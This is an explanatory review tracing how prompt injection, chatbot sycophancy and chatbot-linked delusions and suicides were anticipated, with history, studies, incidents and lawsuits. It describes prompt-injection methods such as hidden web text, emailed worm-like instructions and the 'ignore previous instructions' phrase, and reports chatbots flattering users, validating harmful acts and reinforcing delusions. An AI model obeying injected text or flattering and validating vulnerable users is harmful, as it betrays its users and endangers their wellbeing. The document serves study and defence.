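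In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) described attacks in which the malicious instructions come from someone other than the user. A chatbot that searches the web puts the pages it finds into the same input as the user's question, so an attacker can write instructions on a page and wait for somebody else's chatbot to read it. Greshake and colleagues called this *indirect prompt injection*. The victim is a user who has typed nothing unusual and may never see the instructions, since the attacker can make them invisible to people.

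They tested the idea on applications they had built themselves and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. When Bing Chat was open in the Edge browser's sidebar, hidden text on the current page could steer the chatbot's answers. The attacker only had to supply a goal, because the model could work out how to persuade the user without a full script.

Attackers could also put instructions in emails, or in the comments or code of a software library that a programming assistant reads. An emailed attack could spread like a computer worm if it made an assistant forward the same instructions to the user's contacts, whose assistants would then do the same. Greshake and colleagues also expected attackers to steal private data, send users to fraudulent websites and distort summaries of the news.

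These forecasts were much better at predicting who the victims would be than anything from 2022, and they came while search chatbots were still new. They were less informative about how often attackers would try it, although Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the method needed little skill or money and almost no knowledge of the model.

### Whistles, databases and a confused compiler

Computer security had dealt with similar faults for decades. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, starts with the American telephone network, which used a 2600 Hz tone as a control signal on the same line as the conversation. A caller with the right whistle could therefore send commands to the network. SQL injection exploits the same kind of confusion between data and commands in a database.

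The closest precedent is a permissions problem that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It occurred at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write to a protected directory to save statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging information. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the protected directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

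The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy* because it acted for two parties and could not keep their permissions separate. An AI assistant that reads email from strangers and has permission to send messages for its owner is in much the same position.

| System | What the outsider supplied | Result | Remedy |
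|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone network | A 2600 Hz whistle | The network treated it as a control signal | A separate channel for control signals |
| Database | Code typed in place of a name | The database ran it, and could delete a table | Parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately |
| Tymshare's compiler | The name of the billing file | The compiler overwrote the billing records | *Capabilities*, which both identify a file and give permission to use it |

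With capabilities, a user gives the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file has no token for it, and so cannot direct the compiler to it.

All three remedies separate what belongs to the operator from what the outsider supplies. Willison hoped for something similar in GPT-3, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a version with both inputs, but Niel Thiart pointed out that it still followed instructions in the data. By April 2023, Willison thought true separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing language models.

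### Why it took until 2022

The simplest explanation is that a model has to be good at following instructions before an attacker can exploit that ability. OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 to continue text, and developers had to write prompts carefully to get it to do tasks. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that models trained with human feedback to follow instructions were now the default for developers. Preamble says it emailed OpenAI about prompt injection just over three months later.

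Experiments support this explanation. Sandoval (2026), in *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today*, recalls tests from 2022 in which attacks on undefended GPT-3 models worked about 31 percent of the time. They worked more often on Davinci, the largest model, than on the smaller versions, and much more often than on its predecessor, GPT-2. Sandoval attributes Davinci's vulnerability to the same skill at following instructions that made it useful.

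But OpenAI had deployed an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 in January 2021, 16 months before Preamble's email. Selvi also showed that an attack doesn't need instructions. If a prompt asks for the Spanish translation of an English sentence, the attacker can add several made-up pairs in which the output repeats the input, and the model continues that pattern instead of translating. Selvi's demonstration dates from December 2022, so it doesn't prove that the trick would have worked in 2020, but GPT-3 was built to continue patterns. Weak instruction-following therefore explains why nobody hijacked much older models, but not all of the delay with GPT-3.

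Another possibility is that the people who knew about injection attacks weren't studying language models. Branch and colleagues, for instance, described their attack as an adversarial example, like the altered digits that fool image classifiers. They calculated how many characters or words it changed, although an injected instruction doesn't have to be a small change to an existing input. Greshake and colleagues wrote that researchers in machine-learning security might have ignored this area.

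People with a background in software recognised the attack almost as soon as they saw it. Willison compared it to SQL injection in his first post. In *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2022), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he "had not previously considered" it. The first reader to comment asked whether it wasn't just an AI version of a Microsoft Word macro, a small program hidden in a document. Another wrote that engineers had known about this type of problem since the late 1960s.

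Such comparisons are easy to make in hindsight, and Schneier's remark shows that decades of security experience were not enough. The question posted on 13 May is better evidence because it came before the publicity. The person who asked it knew about SQL injection and how developers built products on GPT-3. Finding the flaw probably required only someone familiar with both fields to ask the question, not years of joint research.

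The third explanation is that people had a different attacker in mind. In January 2022, OpenAI warned that models trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse if someone told them to produce unsafe text. That March, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies. In both posts, the danger is a customer who uses the model to harm other people. Neither discusses a customer who turns a company's product against the company, or a stranger who turns an assistant against its user.

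*WebGPT* (2021) came closer to anticipating prompt injection than any other work from before May 2022. It described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching and reading web pages. The paper considered whether live web access might let the model edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and judged this risk very low because the model could only send searches and follow existing links. That reasoning did not address what a web page might do to the model. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, later judged that WebGPT had no defence against an attacker who tried to replace its goal.

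The assumption about attackers explains indirect injection best. In the first public attacks, the attacker was still a user, and anyone who thought of the operator as a possible victim could have anticipated them. Anticipating indirect injection also required imagining an attacker who might not use the product at all. Greshake and colleagues did so five months after Goodside's posts, when chatbots that read the web were already reaching the public.

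Willison found a related idea in earlier research on *universal adversarial triggers*, sequences of words that push a model towards a particular answer when attached to any input. Both attacks join hostile text to innocent text, but a trigger is a sequence that happens to disrupt a model's prediction, while a prompt injection is an instruction that anyone can write. No known warning from before May 2022 described the attack on a product as @himbodhisattva did.

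### A deputy that stays confused

On 8 December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two had become dangerous. A database treats commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can guarantee that it never runs a customer's name as a command. He wrote that a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but these measures add a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

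This argument leaves open whether a future model could reliably tell instructions from information. People also receive both in the same language and usually cope, though they make mistakes. CERT.at describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary and asked the secretary to handle it, meaning to check it. The secretary did what the email asked. But a database engineer can rule out SQL injection by design, while a developer who trains a model to resist prompt injection can only measure how often it still fails.

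In 2022, Sandoval and colleagues put markers around the customer's text and trained models to ignore any instructions between the markers. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports that successful attacks on the smaller GPT-3 models fell to roughly zero. But an attacker who can forge the markers can still get out of the marked area, and Sandoval now regards such training as one layer of protection among several.

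Even an attack that rarely works can do serious harm when it reaches many agents. If an injected instruction works one time in 100, and an attacker puts it on a page that 10,000 agents read, about 100 of them will follow it. The harm depends on what those agents have permission to do.

David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting its actions through ordinary software, whose rules injected text can't change. He endorses a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email should then be unable to open its owner's private files, whatever the email says. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-security software, proposes using Hardy's capabilities for the same purpose.

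Such limits make an agent less useful. People want an assistant that can read a stranger's invitation, check a private calendar and send a reply, which requires outside text and the owner's authority at the same time. CERT.at suggests finer permissions, so that an email could lead an agent to propose an appointment but not delete one, and admits that these would be horribly complex to manage. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

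Agents that browse the web are especially exposed to prompt injection because they read pages written by anyone and can act on accounts where their user is logged in. By December 2025, CERT.at had collected cases involving these agents, as well as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Some attacks hid instructions in white text on a white background, and others hid them in an image so that they appeared only when software shrank the image. CERT.at compiled the list from memory and mixed demonstrations with real attacks, so it shows the variety of methods but not how often criminals use them.

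The browser maker Brave found that the attacks on browsing agents resulted from the same failure to separate the user's requests from untrusted web content. CERT.at quotes Brave's conclusion that agentic browsing will be "inherently dangerous" until its safety fundamentally improves. Brave recommended keeping agentic browsing separate from normal browsing and starting it only when the user explicitly asks.

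Developers now warn their customers about the problem. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises them to test whether someone can redirect their product by telling it to ignore its previous instructions, and to have people review outputs wherever possible, especially when the stakes are high. Review is practical when a model drafts a letter, but harder when an agent takes hundreds of small steps to complete a task, because the agent saves time largely by working without anyone checking each step.

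In June 2026, Sandoval said the problem was bigger than in 2022, because a model with tools can take real actions, whereas GPT-3 could only print a bad sentence. David C expects a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if companies keep adding language models to their products without designing for the attack. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and declined as developers adopted safer defaults such as parameterised queries, which have no equivalent for prompt injection.

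## Sycophancy, expected in principle but not at its 2025 severity

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Unlike prompt injection, which had no name when the first vulnerable products appeared, sycophancy had a name, a theory and published tests by the end of 2023. Yet in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

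### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

The theory dates from 21 September 2021, when Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* compared training a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The child can't judge a business plan or check references, so they hire whoever makes the best impression. Some candidates are "Saints", who want to help, and others are "Schemers", who have plans of their own. "Sycophants" do whatever makes the child happy now, regardless of what happens to the company later.

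Cotra argued that training on human approval has the same weakness, because evaluators sometimes approve of things that only look good. A model that gives financial advice might put customers' money into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the money disappears. A biotechnology model might secretly release a pathogen so that it could quickly produce a cure. If people found out and penalised the model, it might become honest or learn to hide the evidence better.

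All these examples involve powerful systems doing work that their supervisors can't check, not everyday uses such as asking a chatbot who was right in an argument.

### The first measurements

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues tested whether models repeat a user's opinions. The user gives a short biography and some views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question on the same subject. Larger models chose the user's preferred answer more often, according to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

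Few people talk to a chatbot that way, so *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and criticised it more when the user claimed to dislike it. When the user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. A tentative wrong guess from the user reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27 percent. When the user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, the assistants discussed it as hers, although they could name the real poet when asked.

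### How approval turns into agreement

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause of sycophancy in the human ratings that developers use for training. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which answer people had preferred 71 percent of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

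Training can turn such a small preference into a strong habit. In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 56 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model learns to give agreement a bonus of log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. In the usual form of RLHF, fully optimising the language model multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. If β is 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by about 11. A model that originally agreed half the time would then agree 92 percent of the time.

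These numbers are illustrative, and truthful answers earn a bonus too. When the user is wrong, the outcome depends on which bonus is larger. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they studied the reward model for Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its praise and repeat users' mistakes, but hardly more likely to adopt their wrong answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy.

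The reward model scored a persuasive false answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model still scored the false answer higher 45 percent of the time for the hardest misconceptions, and human raters chose it over 35 percent of the time. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so this experiment mostly shows that false answers can fool people. It is good evidence for the problem Cotra described, but weaker evidence on whether people reward answers that flatter them.

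### Do models flatter before anyone rates them?

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, not on human approval. If base models are already sycophantic, training on approval can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews a dispute about whether they are. Perez and colleagues had found that large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Another group found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM.

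Part of the difficulty is that a model can change its answer less often just because it is more certain. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80 percent and a particular wrong answer 10 percent. The right answer's lead is log 0.80 − log 0.10, or about 2.1. If the user suggests the wrong answer, the lead shrinks, and Yao and colleagues call the size of this reduction the *push*. A push of 2.5 would change this model's answer, but it would not change the answer of a model that started with 98 percent and 1 percent, a lead of 4.6. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more independent, although the user's suggestion affected both equally.

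Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, and measured separately how they responded to a claim in the prompt and to a user's objection. They found that the two behaviours had different origins. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in its prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason. After further training, every model the researchers could compare with its base gave in more often. When the user named another answer, trained models abandoned 61 to 100 percent of their correct answers. Perez and colleagues had tested how models respond to a claim in the prompt, so their result is compatible with later researchers' conclusion that training makes models give in to objections.

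Training on human preferences may still not be the main cause of sycophancy. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example answers before training it on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage. The table gives the models' average scores for *social sycophancy*, which includes validating users, accepting their premises and avoiding direct advice.

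| Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Most of the increase came from the example answers. Across three tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

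Yang and colleagues also found that base models often abandoned correct answers under pressure. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' result, but Yao and colleagues used a bare objection, whereas Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate rebuttals with reasons and citations. A base model that yields to a rebuttal full of citations may just be deferring to what is in the text.

Yang and colleagues also point out a weakness in their case against preferences. Large commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly. The results for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters also may not apply to much larger ones. Approval is probably one cause among several, and its importance depends on how a company trains its model.

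### Four days in April

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

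OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could sometimes make the problem worse.

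This explanation fits the theory well, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. Neither of its two accounts gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the model became.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's *offline evaluations*, which run a model on prepared questions before release. The small number of users who tried it in an *A/B test* also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over its testers' impressions and released the update.

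The A/B test was less reassuring than it looked because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the new training signal. A model trained to please users should do well on a test of whether it pleases them. Of the people involved, only the expert testers judged the answers independently of whether users liked them.

### Advice after a quarrel

Much less conspicuous flattery is common in other models too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

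The models took the poster's side in 51 percent of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts. In one Reddit case, described by The Decoder, the poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o sided with the poster.

The study's best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. According to Stanford (2026), this figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It is best understood as a gap of 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase over zero is meaningless. For general advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent.

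These rates exclude answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For general advice, the median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests, so the 87 percent figure describes the minority of answers in which models took a side.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants and preregistered their analyses. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. One experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. They then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

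| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received flattering replies with people who received critical ones. Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label protected participants from the effect. It was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but a 10 percent fall after one short conversation could matter if millions of people regularly ask chatbots about their relationships.

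Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and in the live chats they were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to the flattering chatbot. These results are stronger evidence about flattery than the 2023 misconceptions experiment because people were rating answers about their own conduct.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the critical replies may have caused some of the difference by making people feel less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The main results also cover only the intentions people stated straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

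Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised another objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). Meng argued that highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to how people give advice in real life, and that people flatter each other too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that neutral outsiders are a reasonable comparison because people often see chatbots that way. They had also found similar results using the judgements of paid online workers instead. It is still unclear whether chatbots flatter more than a close friend would.

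### Fooled supervisors and pleased users

In Cotra's examples, people approve of bad work because they can't tell that it is bad. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer about their marriage may not be able to tell either, but they may also enjoy being told they are right. The 2021 forecast correctly described the kind of hazard and one of its main causes, training on approval, but was less accurate about why people would approve. The reason they approve affects the remedy, because expert raters can catch a bad investment plan, but an expert user can still enjoy praise.

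The forecast did not describe the setting or the victims. Cotra worried about systems far more capable than GPT-4o, employed on complex projects, whereas the people exposed in 2025 were ordinary users. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been one of its main concerns. Neither Cotra nor the early measurements suggested that one routine update could make a product used by hundreds of millions of people suddenly much more sycophantic. (The users who became delusional or suicidal after long conversations with chatbots are the subject of the next section.)

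Cotra had also feared that sycophancy would be hard to detect. The April update's sycophancy was crude and easy to detect, and OpenAI noticed it within three days. The flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied fits the forecast better, because participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### A known hazard without a test

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some of its researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

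In that process, the safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, not on a model flattering users who meant no harm. Testers who noticed a change in the model's personality could easily treat it as a question of style. OpenAI used its evaluations of other misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to track progress rather than to block releases.

Existing research had not made the release decision easy either. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier work mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, such as a wrong capital city. A model could do well on such a test and still encourage someone to act on their anger. The 2023 test of tailored praise was closer to the problem, and its code was public, but it had found sycophancy in every assistant tested and set no threshold for cancelling a release. OpenAI could have avoided that difficulty by comparing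 the old and new versions' scores on the test.

Commercial incentives may also have mattered. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy while users prefer it, and suggest that regulators could require tests of model behaviour before release. The April episode only partly supports their argument about incentives. OpenAI trusted favourable user ratings over its testers' doubts, but it then withdrew the model despite those ratings.

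After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Comparing each update with the last should catch another sudden jump in sycophancy. It would not reduce the steady level of flattery that Cheng and colleagues found in all 11 models unless OpenAI also decided how much agreement is acceptable.

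## Delusions, dependence and suicide linked to chatbots

Flattery from a chatbot does most users little harm, but it can do much more harm to someone who is becoming convinced that relatives are spying on them or who is thinking about suicide. Warnings about people's attachment to chatbots go back to the 1960s, and in 2023 a psychiatrist suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions.

### From ELIZA to a psychiatrist's guess

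In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published an account of ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation by picking out keywords. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, ELIZA answered a remark about a user's mother by asking to hear more about her. In its best-known script, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum wrote that it was hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human, and he saw a danger in how easily it created an illusion of understanding.

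In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He concluded that even brief use could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant the mistaken belief that a machine understood them, not *psychosis*, a loss of contact with reality that often involves hallucinations or *delusions* (false beliefs held despite clear evidence). ELIZA mostly repeated users' own words, so it could keep someone talking but could not invent new evidence for a false belief.

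DeepMind's taxonomy of 2021 and 2022 applied Weizenbaum's concern to language models. Weidinger and colleagues expected that people who thought of a chatbot as human-like might rely on it too much, confide in it and become easier to manipulate. They labelled these risks "anticipated" in 2022, but did not discuss psychosis.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in an August 2023 editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger psychosis in people predisposed to it. He had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. His main argument, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, was that a chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction might be the trigger,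 especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that he also hypothesised that the technology's complexity leaves room for paranoia.

Østergaard made up examples of what clinicians might see. In one, a patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a patient believed that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet's climate. Østergaard urged clinicians to get to know the technology so they would recognise such cases. *Chatbots and delusions*, a later article, acknowledges that his concern was then "merely based on speculation".

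Nobody had verified a case, but two incidents already in the news resembled one. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing his fears about climate change with a chatbot. That July, a London court heard that Jaswant Singh Chail had told a Replika chatbot about his plan to kill the Queen, and that it had encouraged him. Police had caught him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, and the judge later found that he had been psychotic.

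Neither case established that a chatbot had triggered a delusion, so the editorial still narrowly counts as an advance warning of that hazard. It came too late to be an advance warning of suicides linked to chatbots, but the 2021 DeepMind report was one, because it described the test in which a GPT-3 chatbot told a fictitious patient to kill themselves.

Other psychiatrists were slow to take up the subject. In *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?*, Patel and Hussain (2024) still found very little discussion of whether chatbots might lead mentally ill people to commit crimes. They warned that some of the most popular chatbots tended to intensify users' negative feelings.

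### What developers tested before 2025

A *system card* describes a model's risks and the tests its developer ran before release. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, listed advice or encouragement to self-harm among the kinds of harmful content the company had looked for. Its card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, discussed emotional reliance. Some testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for example by saying this was their last day together. OpenAI wrote that the effects over longer periods needed more study, but released the model.

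No major developer's system card from before 2025 appears to report testing whether a model reinforced delusions. OpenAI's account supports this. In October 2025 it described its tests for suicide and self-harm as long-standing, and announced it was adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

Even the older tests could miss failures that appear late in a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model might correctly recommend a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that evaluators should study how conversations develop, because some users drift into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already produced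 disturbing messages late in a widely reported conversation.

### Deaths described in lawsuits

The best-known evidence comes from bereaved families, most of whom are suing. Their claims are allegations that no court has tested at trial.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he took his own life in February 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he had become dependent on role-playing characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

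Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes transcripts from his family in which he later called ChatGPT his only friend. It replied that his brother had met only the side of him he let people see, but that it had seen everything and was "still your friend". His parents' lawyer says ChatGPT validated everything he said. Raine died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy, so that update cannot explain his death.

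Stein-Erik Soelberg's case is closer to what Østergaard had imagined. In August 2025, Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut with a history of mental illness, killed his mother and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes his estate's allegations that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that people he knew were trying to kill him.

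By contrast, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, say he had no such history. They allege that his conversations with ChatGPT moved from Stoicism to nihilism over three months, and that the chatbot presented suicide in harmful ways, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right, warnings only about people with a known vulnerability were too narrow. But families do not always know about a teenager's earlier distress.

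Chat transcripts are better evidence than recollections because they record what a person and a chatbot wrote. But lawyers choose which parts to publish, and OpenAI says the Raine complaint left out important context. Even a complete transcript could not show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### Patients and case reports

Users and their relatives began writing to Østergaard after his editorial. His follow-up two years later, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), described a move from guesswork to emerging cases. The letters were a reason to investigate, but people who agreed with him were the most likely to write.

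Clinicians can examine a patient for explanations other than the chatbot, and they often find some. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her phone held thousands of messages with a chatbot, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a slight fever and a cold, and had not slept for a week. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors but not the primary cause.

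In the largest clinical study so far, Østergaard's group searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for notes that mentioned "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening or more firmly held delusions.

The figure of 38 in 54,000, about 7 in 10,000, is not the rate of harm. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. It also had no comparison group, and worsening delusions might have led some patients to use chatbots more. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* nevertheless reported that chatbots "were reinforcing" delusions, a stronger claim than the study's "potentially harmful".

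Research on *AI psychosis*, the popular name for these cases, is still limited. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) write in *Delusions by design* that chatbots appear to amplify psychotic thinking and may validate ideas of persecution or grandeur. Hamilton Morrin and others also reviewed media reports for *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026. Such a review can reveal patterns across cases, but it depends on which stories journalists chose to cover. The table of numbered "cases" in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes an expert commentary (number 21) and a literature review (number 22), so its numbering overstates how many patients have been described.

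*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. All the chatbots reinforced the delusions to some extent, and did so more when the user only hinted at them. Elaine Shen and colleagues published a related test of psychotic prompts in March 2026, which Psychiatric News covered in *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. These experiments are good evidence of what chatbots write, but neither involved real patients.

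In 2025, a team from MIT and OpenAI studied dependence more directly by having 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much they used the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use rather than resulted from it.

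### More than a million users a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentage of ChatGPT's weekly users whose messages showed signs of a crisis. The numbers of people below apply those percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the total OpenAI reported at the time.

| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
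| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows may overlap, so adding them up could count some people more than once. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. If its method wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 people would be false alarms. It could also miss people who never mention their symptoms.

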